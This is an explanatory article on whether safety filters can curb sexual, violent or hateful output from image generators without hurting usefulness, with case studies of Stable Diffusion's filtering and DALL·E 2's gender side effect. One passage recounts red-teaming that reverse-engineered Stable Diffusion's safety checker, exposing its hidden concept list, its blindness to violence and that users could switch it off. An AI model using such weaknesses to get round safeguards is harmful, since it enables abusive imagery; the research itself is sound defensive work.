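# Whether safety filters can suppress objectionable outputs of image generators without losing usefulness

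## How image generators work and where safeguards act

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Many products also accept an uploaded picture. These models learn from captioned images, often many millions and mostly from the web, and people use them to draw almost anything. Some of the results are sexual, violent or hateful, and some abuse real people. Companies that build or host image generators therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop objectionable images. A safeguard can be a filter, a change to the training data, or a change to the model itself.

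Judging whether safeguards can suppress objectionable images without making generators useless means asking how much of that output they remove, how many harmless requests they refuse and harmless pictures they spoil, and whether the output is a fault at all. If somebody types "a woman reading on a train" and gets a naked woman, the generator has malfunctioned. If somebody asks for a naked woman and gets one, the generator has worked, and any objection is to the request or to the decision to serve it. Objectionable images are unrequested output when the prompt was harmless and requested output when the prompt asked for them. Better engineering can fix the malfunctions that produce unrequested output, but requested output also raises the question of who may ask for what.

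### From noise to picture

*MiniDog* (Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching model small enough to follow from start to finish. It has 22 million weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trains in 55 minutes on four consumer graphics cards, using 26,000 photographs of 20 dog breeds. Commercial models are far larger. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* has 32 billion weights, but it belongs to the same family, flow models.

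Each photograph comes with a caption. A text encoder, the part of the system that turns words into numbers, converts the caption, and another network compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, $z_0$. The training program then generates random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes picture and noise:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The main network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the direction that leads from picture to noise, $\epsilon - z_0$. The main part of its error is

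$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0) \big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pictures, noise and values of $t$. The program changes the weights slightly to shrink the error and starts again with another batch of photographs, about 20,000 times in MiniDog's case.

To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It encodes the user's prompt and starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts a direction and the program moves a little the opposite way, towards a picture. FLUX.2 [dev] takes between 28 and 50 steps, after which a decoder expands the grid of numbers into pixels. Diffusion models, the older family that includes the first versions of Stable Diffusion, differ in ways that hardly matter for safeguards. They mix picture and noise in different proportions and predict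 the noise itself, which the program subtracts a little at a time.

The prompt steers each of these steps through the text encoder. Many generators took theirs from CLIP. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained together to match pictures with their captions. A caption and its picture end up close together in a shared space of numbers, so the encoded prompt already points towards what the picture should show. The picture's content is largely settled while it still looks like static. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) observes that the early steps fix the image's layout and that cross-attention layers tie particular words to particular regions.

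The error formula used in training doesn't distinguish nudes from other pictures. It rewards agreement between pictures and captions, so a model trained on captioned nudes meets its training objective when it draws one on request. A model can also draw things it never saw in training. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) warns that users may obtain an unlawful image by combining features that are each lawful. The same ability to combine features makes the models useful, since nobody has photographed most of what people ask for.

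### Five places to intervene

The earliest safeguard is training-data filtering, which removes unsafe images before the model learns from them. Developers usually leave this to automatic classifiers. The generator HiDream-O1-Image, from May 2026, relied on one such classifier (*HiDream-O1-Image*, 2026). *MONET* (2026) describes running three classifiers over a large public dataset and dropping any image that at least one of them flagged, which loses some harmless images but misses fewer harmful ones. Together with an earlier check against a vetted list, this removed 2.1% of the pool and left 118.6 million images. Filtering after training takes far more computing because the model has to be trained again. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 hours of computing on data-centre graphics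 chips.

A developer can also change the text encoder. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to remove unsafe meanings, so a violent prompt no longer produces numbers that represent violence. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026) calls the choice of encoder an upstream commitment because the generator learns to interpret the output of one encoder, and a developer cannot easily replace that encoder once training is under way.

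Safeguards can also change the weights of the finished model. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further to stop it from drawing certain things, and one form of it, concept erasure, targets a single concept, such as nudity. Black Forest Labs says that several rounds of safety fine-tuning reduced the vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The tests behind those figures, which the company commissioned from an outside firm, Cinder, covered only sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent, not gore or hate.

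The remaining two places lie outside the model. A prompt filter checks the request and blocks or rewrites it before any drawing starts. In a common design, which Zhang and colleagues set out, the operator keeps a list $P$ of unsafe example prompts and compares each new prompt $p$ with all of them in the text encoder's space. The filter blocks the request if

$$\max_{p^* \in P} S\big(f(p), f(p^*)\big) > \tau$$

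where $f$ is the encoder, $S$ a measure of similarity and $\tau$ a threshold that the operator chooses. With a lower $\tau$ the filter catches more harmful prompts and blocks more harmless ones that happen to resemble them. Every filter has some such dial.

An output filter inspects the finished image and withholds it if it breaks the rules. Those rules can be crude. The nudity detector NudeNet looks for body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence score, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) counts an image as unsafe if any of five exposed parts scores above 0.2. This rule ignores context, so it may flag a medical illustration as readily as pornography. An output filter still has the advantage of checking the image itself, which a prompt filter can only predict from the text, but it runs after the computer has already generated the whole image. Liu and Zhang's system, Wukong, tries to avoid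 this by checking the partly formed image after the first few steps. They report accuracy comparable to that of output filters and well above that of prompt filters.

### What survives publication

A company can use all five kinds of safeguard together on its own website. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its files, run them and alter them. The downloaded files reflect whatever the developer did to the training data, the text encoder or the weights. Prompt filters and output filters are separate programs, and the person running the model decides whether to switch them on.

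Developers of open-weight models usually rely on licences because they cannot control how the models are used. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with FLUX.2 [dev], requires users to apply them or review images by hand, and says it may check known operators at random. In its notice for a downloadable generator, NVIDIA tells users to set up their own content filtering and abuse monitoring. Licences only bind people who intend to honour them, which is why Friedrich (who works at Black Forest Labs) and colleagues consider measures taken during training more durable for open-weight releases. In their experiments, however, further training on entirely safe images undid part of the benefit of filtered data. They also found that the share of unsafe output rose across 17 open-weight models released between 2022 and early 2026. A developer who discovers a weakness after release can publish a better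 version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What counts as objectionable

Illegal material, above all sexual images of children, is the least disputed kind of objectionable output, followed closely by sexual images of real people made without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make either kind of sexual image, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover nudes that depict no identifiable person, cartoonish bodies, or medical images to which the patient has agreed.

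Many providers also do not want to serve content that is often lawful, such as ordinary nudity, gore, hateful imagery and scenes of self-harm. The same is true of stereotypes, but a filter that checks images one at a time cannot catch a pattern that appears only across many images. One picture of a male surgeon is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only when a thousand prompts for "a surgeon" all produce men.

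Providers block different content partly because their customers differ. Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust its gore filter to suit their own risks and legitimate uses, and a horror film studio would probably set it differently from a maker of children's apps. Safeguards also depend on how a model is released. The company filters sexual content, hate, violence, gore and self-harm on its hosted service, while the fine-tuning of its downloadable models focuses on child abuse and non-consensual images. Friedrich and colleagues point out that such a release can be safe under its maker's policy but unsafe under a broader one.

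Researchers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. The main classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used to evaluate images sorts unsafe ones into nine categories, including animal cruelty and disasters. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses nine categories, but they include copyright and privacy. A picture of a flooded town could fit the first scheme's disaster category but no category in the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal definition of a harmful prompt. A figure for how much unsafe content a safeguard removes therefore means little unless the reader knows which categories were used.

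Output in all these categories can be requested or unrequested, and European law now gives that distinction some weight. Under the regulation, a user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the forbidden material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended for such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, and a user's request is no defence. The distinction is less clear in practice than in law. If someone types "the aftermath of a cavalry charge" and receives severed limbs, it is debatable whether they asked for them.

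### How researchers measure safety and its cost

The basic measure is the unsafe output rate, the share of generated images that a stated judge calls unsafe on a stated set of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues write it as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi) = \Pr_{\,p\sim\pi,\; y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\big[\,G(y)=1\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the model, $\pi$ the collection of prompts, $y$ an image that the model draws for prompt $p$, and $G$ the judge, which returns 1 for unsafe. The notation is useful because it keeps the judge and the prompts in view, and both move the result a great deal. When four automatic judges scored the same images from one model, their verdicts ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% unsafe. The prompts matter more still. That model produced unsafe images for 1.2% of harmless prompts, about the level of the judge's own mistakes, and for 18.3% of prompts chosen to elicit them. The rate on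 harmless prompts measures unrequested output and the rate on harmful prompts measures requested output, so an average over both answers neither question.

A filter's hit rate is the share of harmful requests or images it stops, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it stops by mistake. Evaluating a filter requires both rates, since one that blocks everything has a perfect hit rate.

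Over-refusal is a false positive in which a user enters a harmless prompt and gets no picture. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal whenever a system returns no image or a fully masked one. For harmful prompts, they also report a safe response rate, which counts both refusals and images that at least two of three automatic judges find harmless. For example, a generator that answers a request for pornography with a clothed figure has responded safely without refusing.

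Safeguards can reduce usefulness by refusing harmless requests or by making harmless images worse. Worse images are harder to notice because the user still gets a picture and has no better version to compare it with. Filters that block mainly cause refusals, while changes to the data, the encoder or the weights mainly risk worse pictures. Rewriting prompts also carries this second risk. Cheng and colleagues tried it as a remedy for over-refusal and found that it often changed what the user had meant.

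Three automatic scores are common for this second cost. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how realistic a set of images looks by comparing it with a set of reference images, usually real photographs. A standard image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the score compares the averages $\mu$ and the spreads $\Sigma$ of the reference set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

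$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt overall. TIFA is more detailed and uses questions about the image to check whether it shows the objects, counts, colours and relations in the prompt. If the prompt is "two red cups on a blue plate" and the image shows blue cups on a red plate, CLIPScore may barely drop, while TIFA includes a question about each colour.

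FID in particular can be misleading. When Esmailizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their dog model on 2,000 high-quality pictures, two scores trained to predict human preference improved but FID got worse, because the new pictures had moved the model away from the reference photographs. FID also measures a whole set of images at once, often generated from captions of everyday scenes. Such captions rarely mention breastfeeding or surgery, so a safeguard could ruin pictures of either and leave FID almost unchanged.

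### Why a good filter can block mostly harmless requests

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, far fewer than ChatGPT's image generator handles in a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. Its filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

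The filter is no worse than its specification. Harmless requests are simply so numerous that 1% of them outweighs nearly all of the harmful ones. If $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the share of requests that are harmful, then the share of blocked requests that deserved it is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

which comes to 9% here. With the same filter and a different public, the picture changes completely:

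| Harmful requests | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 |

The bottom row roughly matches the mix of prompts in the benchmarks. The test sets that Cheng and colleagues ran contain 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones, and nine in ten of the prompts that Friedrich and colleagues used are meant to provoke unsafe images. Such a mix is useful for finding weaknesses, but Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reflect typical use. On a general-purpose service, a filter that performs very well on such a set can still block ten harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. If one request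 in a thousand is harmful, reducing that ratio to one to one would require cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.1% while still catching as many harmful requests.

The acceptable number of false alarms per correct block depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone whose birthday card the filter blocks can reword the prompt, but a sexual image of a real child does lasting damage, so a hundred false alarms for each such image caught may be acceptable. A hundred would clearly be too many for cartoon gore. A provider can also improve the ratio without improving the filter, by applying the strictest check only where harmful requests are concentrated, such as uploaded photographs of people with a request to change their clothes.

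## Stable Diffusion 1 and 2: a filter on images, then on training data

Stable Diffusion, which the startup Stability AI released with several partners in August 2022, was an image generator that anyone could download and run on their own computer. The first version came with an output filter meant to block sexual images. Three months later, Stability AI turned to removing such images from the training data. Newer generators have since overtaken every model discussed here, and those models' trouble with hands and limbs is little evidence of what a generator can draw in late 2026. The case is still useful because one developer tried both safeguards on successive versions of the same product, while many people watched and commented publicly.

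### A black square instead of a picture

The output filter was called the safety checker. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its construction from the published code, since nobody had documented it. The checker passes the picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. It then compares this embedding with 17 fixed ones, each made in advance from a word or short phrase. Because CLIP places pictures near fitting captions, a picture of a naked person should land near the embedding of "nude". The measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

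$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The checker withholds a picture $x$, and shows a black square in its place, if

$$\max_{1\le i\le 17}\big[\cos(e(x),c_i)-\tau_i+\delta(x)\big]>0$$

Here $e(x)$ is the picture's embedding, $c_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th concept, and $\tau_i$ is that concept's threshold. The term $\delta(x)$ is normally 0 but rises to 0.01 if the picture is close to any of three further concepts, all describing young children, which makes the check slightly stricter.

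The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. They look low because CLIP seldom gives a picture and a phrase a high similarity, even when the phrase describes the picture well. The table below uses three of the real thresholds with invented similarities for two pictures, one of a woman in a swimsuit on a beach and one of a battlefield strewn with bodies.

| Concept | Threshold | Beach: similarity | Beach: margin | Battlefield: similarity | Battlefield: margin |
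|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.18 | 0.150 | −0.030 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| nude | 0.19 | 0.185 | −0.005 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| explicit content | 0.19 | 0.160 | −0.030 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

If the other 14 margins are also negative, the user sees both pictures. The beach scene passes narrowly. If the woman's small daughter were playing beside her and the similarities stayed the same, $\delta$ would add 0.01 to each margin, raising the one for "nude" to +0.005, and the checker would black out an ordinary family picture. The battlefield is far from being blocked, and more blood would make no difference, because all 17 concepts concern nudity or sex rather than violence or gore.

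*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) describes a method that steers a picture away from chosen concepts during generation. With a short list of concepts that included violence and nudity, the method cut the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 15.93% to 5.26%. When the researchers used concepts from Stable Diffusion's checker instead, the share of generally inappropriate pictures rose. They suggest that those concepts address only sexual content, and that steering may also have lowered the pictures' quality, which can make them more disturbing.

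App developers in 2022 could not easily discover the gap, because the team behind the checker had published the 17 embeddings without the words they encoded. According to the first version's model card, which survives in Hugging Face's *sd nsfw*, the words were withheld to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The team gave Rando and colleagues another reason, which was to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues reconstructed the list of words anyway and objected that secrecy had kept developers from seeing that they needed a separate filter for violence.

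The checker also made mistakes in detecting sexual content. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports on pictures generated for a long list of terms, such as "Coucal" (a bird) and "Soccer Ball". The checker blacked out 4,620 of them, or 1.76%, which implies a total of about 262,000. The terms that set it off included "System Clock", while some plainly sexual pictures got through. The count does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so 1.76% is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate for prompts like these. That limit is still high for a service where few people ask for anything sexual.

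Some of the checker's errors depended on who was named in the prompt. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP placed pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), and the checker inherited that association. The checker was also prone to such errors because it measured only how close a picture was to forbidden concepts, not to harmless ones. In their 2026 work on prompts, Zhang and colleagues compare each request with both a set of harmful concepts and a set of harmless ones.

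*Safe Latent Diffusion*, a 2023 study of how to reduce inappropriate output, left the checker out of its measurements because of its high false-positive rate, but called it suitable for warning users and holding back doubtful pictures. That distinction is fair, because a black square only delays a user by a few seconds and makes them try again, while a biased measuring tool can ruin an experiment. Researchers were still testing the checker against newer filters in 2025.

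The safety checker's greater weakness, as with any output filter on a downloadable model, was that users could leave it off, although the model card called it part of the intended use. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*, people could pay to use Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it free and run it without any. Rando and colleagues report that the developers added the checker three days before the public release, and that the earlier release to researchers did not include it. The checker could protect people from seeing nudes by accident, but it could do little to stop someone at home from generating them on purpose. Rando and colleagues concluded that removing sensitive pictures from the training set would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter.

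### Taking the pictures out of the training data

Stability AI filtered NSFW images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the decision on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." His argument relies on the fact that generators can combine what they have learned separately, so a model that can draw children and can draw sex can draw the two together. Mostaque challenged his critics to explain why anyone should publish a model with both, and said that none had given a comprehensible explanation.

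The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images assembled by the non-profit LAION. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* says that the developers filtered out pornography with a LAION classifier, which scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. They set the cut-off at 0.1, which the card calls conservative. A holiday snapshot that scored 0.3, for instance, would be excluded even though its score meant it was more likely safe than not. The developers also dropped pictures that scored below 4.5 on a separate scale of visual appeal.

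Like the checker, this filter targeted pornography. According to the card, LAION-5B contains violent as well as sexual pictures, and the filtering only partly remedies this. Some users nevertheless assumed that the new model was safe by design. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2*, someone who ran a Twitter bot noticed that the old checker now seemed to be off by default and asked how to restore it. Another user replied that they had thought version 2 was inherently safe.

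Complaints began almost at once. Some users accused Stability AI of censorship, and one moderator of a project for unrestricted models said that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing things. Others complained about quality, above all in pictures of people. Stability AI conceded much of the criticism of quality within weeks. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new training set had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get a good picture of a person.

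We would expect this from an overly sensitive classifier. Classifiers rarely mistake a photograph of a mountain for pornography, but they sometimes make that mistake with a photograph of a swimmer, a dancer or a baby in a bath. A nudity filter's false positives are therefore mostly pictures of people, and a cut-off of 0.1 evidently produced many of these errors.

Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the developers raised the filter's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, so that it removed only images the classifier was almost certain about. They then trained the base version of 2.0 for another 220,000 steps on the more loosely filtered images. Stability AI said that the filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that the resulting model was better at anatomy and hands. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* likewise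 described the old filter as overly aggressive and the new release as a response to criticism of how 2.0 drew humans.

The repair offers some evidence about why a filter against pornography might spoil pictures of clothed people. The model might need nudes to learn anatomy, or the filter might discard harmless photographs of people along with the nudes. In the first case, any developer who removes nudes has to accept worse bodies, while in the second a more accurate classifier would avoid most of the damage. Stability AI's account favours the second explanation, since bodies improved while, by its own description, adult content stayed out. But a cut-off of 0.98 must also have let back in some pictures that the classifier rated at 0.9 or 0.95, and many of those were probably nudes, though the company published no count of the restored images.

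The improvement cannot be credited to the looser filter alone, because version 2.1 also had more training. The larger version of the model was trained for 55,000 steps on the strictly filtered pictures and then 155,000 on the loosely filtered ones. A fair comparison would have trained a second copy of 2.0 for all 210,000 steps on the strict set, then prompted both models for the same pictures of people. Stability AI reported no such test. The evaluation on its model card uses 10,000 random captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and gives no separate result for people. The card does warn that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly". Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* shows that the card for 2.1 repeats this warning word for word, so the warning is not evidence about the filter.

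The change from version 1 to 2.0 is even harder to interpret, because the developers trained 2.0 from scratch and also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a text encoder developed by LAION. Some of the loudest complaints resulted from the new encoder. Users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist whose name was popular in prompts, no longer worked, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed his pictures. Mostaque said that it had not. He explained that OpenAI's encoder had been trained on many pictures of celebrities and artists, that LAION's had not, and that users would have to get used to writing different prompts. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, likewise attributed the loss of sexual content to the data and the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder. Users whose old prompts for portraits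 stopped working in November 2022 could not tell which change was responsible.

The filter's effect on unsafe outputs is no better documented than its effect on usefulness. Neither model card gives an unsafe output rate, so readers cannot tell how much less nudity version 2.0 produced than version 1, or how much of that reduction was lost in 2.1. The filter did have one clear advantage over the checker, because users could not switch it off and had to train the model further to get the missing content back. Mostaque presented this as part of the plan. He argued that removing something from a trained model is hard and adding it is much easier, so Stability AI would supply a plain base model and users could add what they liked. This answered the charge of censorship, but it also limited what the filter could achieve, since users could and did train the content back in.

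### The woman on the grass

The argument resumed in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* called it the company's most advanced open text-to-image model and said it was small enough to run on home computers. Users soon found that it often could not draw a human body. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* mentions arms that merged into legs and people with three legs. A harmless request for a woman lying on grass became the best-known example of the failure.

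PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that many users blamed censorship. They had a reason to suspect it, because *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper on the new models, says that the developers used automatic detectors to remove explicit pictures before training at scale. The paper gives no threshold, so we can't tell whether the filter was closer to that of 2.0 or that of 2.1. It says the developers also removed near-duplicates and pictures with low automatic ratings for attractiveness. Either step could also have reduced the number of unusual poses.

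The most prominent advocate of the censorship theory was Justin Maier, who founded Civitai, a site where people share modified versions of image generators. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes him as blaming "safety", meaning Stability AI's own safety from liability. Maier had said much the same about SDXL, a model from July 2023. In his view, the things a model learns affect one another, so leaving genitals out of the training data could make it worse at drawing fingers. This theory that models need nudes has some basis, because a network uses the same weights for many subjects, but Maier offered no measurement, and he had an interest in the answer because his site hosted adult models. The 404 Media reporter could not establish whether the theory was right, and Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment.

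In July, Stability AI's *License Update* gave a vague explanation, attributing the problem mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". It did not mention the safety filter. Users could read this as an admission that the filter was to blame, since removing explicit pictures makes some poses rarer. But the explanation is equally consistent with a collection that had few pictures of people lying down to begin with, or with the removal of unattractive pictures.

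In October the company's chief technology officer, Hanno Basse, gave a more specific explanation in VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models*. He said that several choices about the model and its data, made for the large version with 8 billion weights, had not suited the much smaller Medium. By his account, the problem was a mismatch between data and model size, so a filter that worked for the large model might have hurt the small one.

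Some evidence from users points the same way. In April, before anyone could download Medium, Tom's Guide's *I just put Stable Diffusion 3 AI to the test* reported that Stable Diffusion 3, used through an online service, drew hands holding a cup of coffee with the right number of fingers and joints. In a discussion that the user j4k3 started about Medium, another participant ran one prompt through both the online version and the downloadable one, which has 2 billion weights, and found the online picture dramatically better. If both versions learned from the same filtered pictures, as the research paper implies, then filtering alone cannot explain the malformed bodies, though it could still have contributed. This evidence is weak because it consists of a few hand-picked pictures from an online service whose workings outsiders could not inspect.

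404 Media reported that some users generated better bodies by putting sexual terms into the negative prompt, a second text box that lists what the picture should not contain. This doesn't clearly support either side. If the model had learned nothing about nudity, steering away from it should have made little difference, so some explicit pictures may have survived the filter. But the terms may instead have been associated with badly drawn pictures in general. Negative prompts were already a popular fix for mangled hands in version 2, and Stability AI had recommended them for that purpose, so the effect may have had little to do with sex.

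The company replaced Medium with a 3.5 version in October 2024. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* says that the company decided against a quick fix and changed the Medium model's architecture and training procedure. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) noted that the announcement included such a picture. The announcement does not mention a looser filter, whereas in December 2022 the company openly blamed its filter and said it had adjusted it. This is only weak evidence against the censorship theory, because Basse also credited better selection and captioning of the training pictures for the new series' closer match to prompts, and a company under pressure over sexual images had good reason not to announce a looser filter.

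The developer admitted that version 2.0's filter damaged pictures of people. Filtering is also a plausible cause of version 3's problems with people, but there is at least one other good explanation. No one measured the damage from filtering in either case. Doing so would require two copies of one model, identical except for the filtering of their training data, and a set of harmless prompts that ask for people in many poses. Researchers later ran a similar experiment with a different model, which they trained on seven mixtures of safe and unsafe images.

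## DALL·E 2 and Gemini: safeguards that changed who appears in the pictures

OpenAI had made a simpler comparison of this kind in 2022, while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2. It trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on a large collection of web pictures and the other on what remained after a filter had removed sexual and violent ones. As OpenAI had expected, the copy trained on filtered pictures drew less explicit and gory content on request. For some prompts it also drew more men and fewer women, a different side effect from that of Stability AI's filter, which had left users with badly drawn people.

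### How a filter against sex removed women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built the filter. Its developers defined each unwanted category, gathered a few hundred examples of pictures inside and outside it, and trained a classifier on them. They improved the classifier in rounds by asking people to label the pictures most likely to expose its mistakes. Some were pictures that an oversensitive version had flagged, most of them harmless, and others resembled sexual or violent pictures that the classifier had missed. Then they set a cautious cut-off because they preferred losing good pictures to keeping bad ones. Their reason, much the same as Mostaque's at Stability AI, was that it is easier to teach a finished model something new than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of several hundred million pictures, and most of the pictures it removed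 broke no rule.

The side effect appeared with the prompt "a ceo", for which the unfiltered copy of GLIDE generated more men than women and the filtered copy generated almost only men. To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the image captions. The filter had used only the images, but the captions gave a rough idea of what it had removed. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%.

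OpenAI suspected two causes. The web may contain more sexualised pictures of women than of men, so that even a perfect filter would remove more women. The classifier may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more readily. If $s$ is the share of a group's pictures that really are sexual or violent, $h$ the filter's hit rate and $f$ its false-positive rate for that group, the filter removes a share

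$$r = sh + (1-s)f$$

Suppose the filter catches every sexual or violent picture, so that $h=1$. If 9.5% of the pictures of women and 1% of those of men are sexual or violent, and the filter also wrongly removes 5% of the harmless pictures of either sex, then it removes about 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men. It removes about the same shares if only 1% of the pictures of either sex are sexual or violent, but it wrongly removes 13% of the harmless pictures of women and 5% of those of men. We cannot tell these cases apart from the word counts, and a more accurate classifier would close the gap only in the second case. Mistakes probably account for a good part of the gap, since most of the removed pictures were harmless.

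The counts also don't fully explain the drop in female CEOs. If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, the filter would have reduced women's share only from 50% to about 48%. Perhaps the loss was much heavier than average among some kinds of pictures, or perhaps the model exaggerated an existing male majority. OpenAI did not publish how many CEOs of each sex the two copies drew.

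### Making the remaining pictures count for more

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. In its example, a filter removes 50 of 100 cat pictures and 75 of 100 dog pictures. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs will draw too many cats. Doubling the error on every dog picture during training has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the balance.

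Nobody has to decide by hand which kinds of picture need the extra weight. OpenAI trained another classifier on an equal mixture of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered collections, and had it estimate which collection each picture $x$ came from. The weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

A picture with an estimated 0.8 chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones. Each dog therefore gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

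The method depends on a fairly weak classifier. A very good one would learn the filter's own rule and classify every surviving picture as having passed it, so it would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could detect that women had become rarer without learning exactly which pictures of women the filter would remove.

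After this reweighting, the two words' frequencies differed from those in the unfiltered captions by only about 1%, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. Reweighting took little effort and repaired most of the damage OpenAI had set out to fix, but it restored the proportions by giving more weight to the remaining photographs of women. The harmless ones that the filter had removed were still missing.

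It is hard to say how common this side effect is. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 2,000 pictures of people at work with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 2.1, whose makers had filtered out pornography, drew men in 77.3% of its pictures, compared with 77.0% for version 1.5. These figures show no sign of the effect OpenAI found, but the two versions also differ in their text encoders and much else.

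Reweighting was meant only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew mostly male CEOs. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* went further and announced a technique to make pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied, but OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

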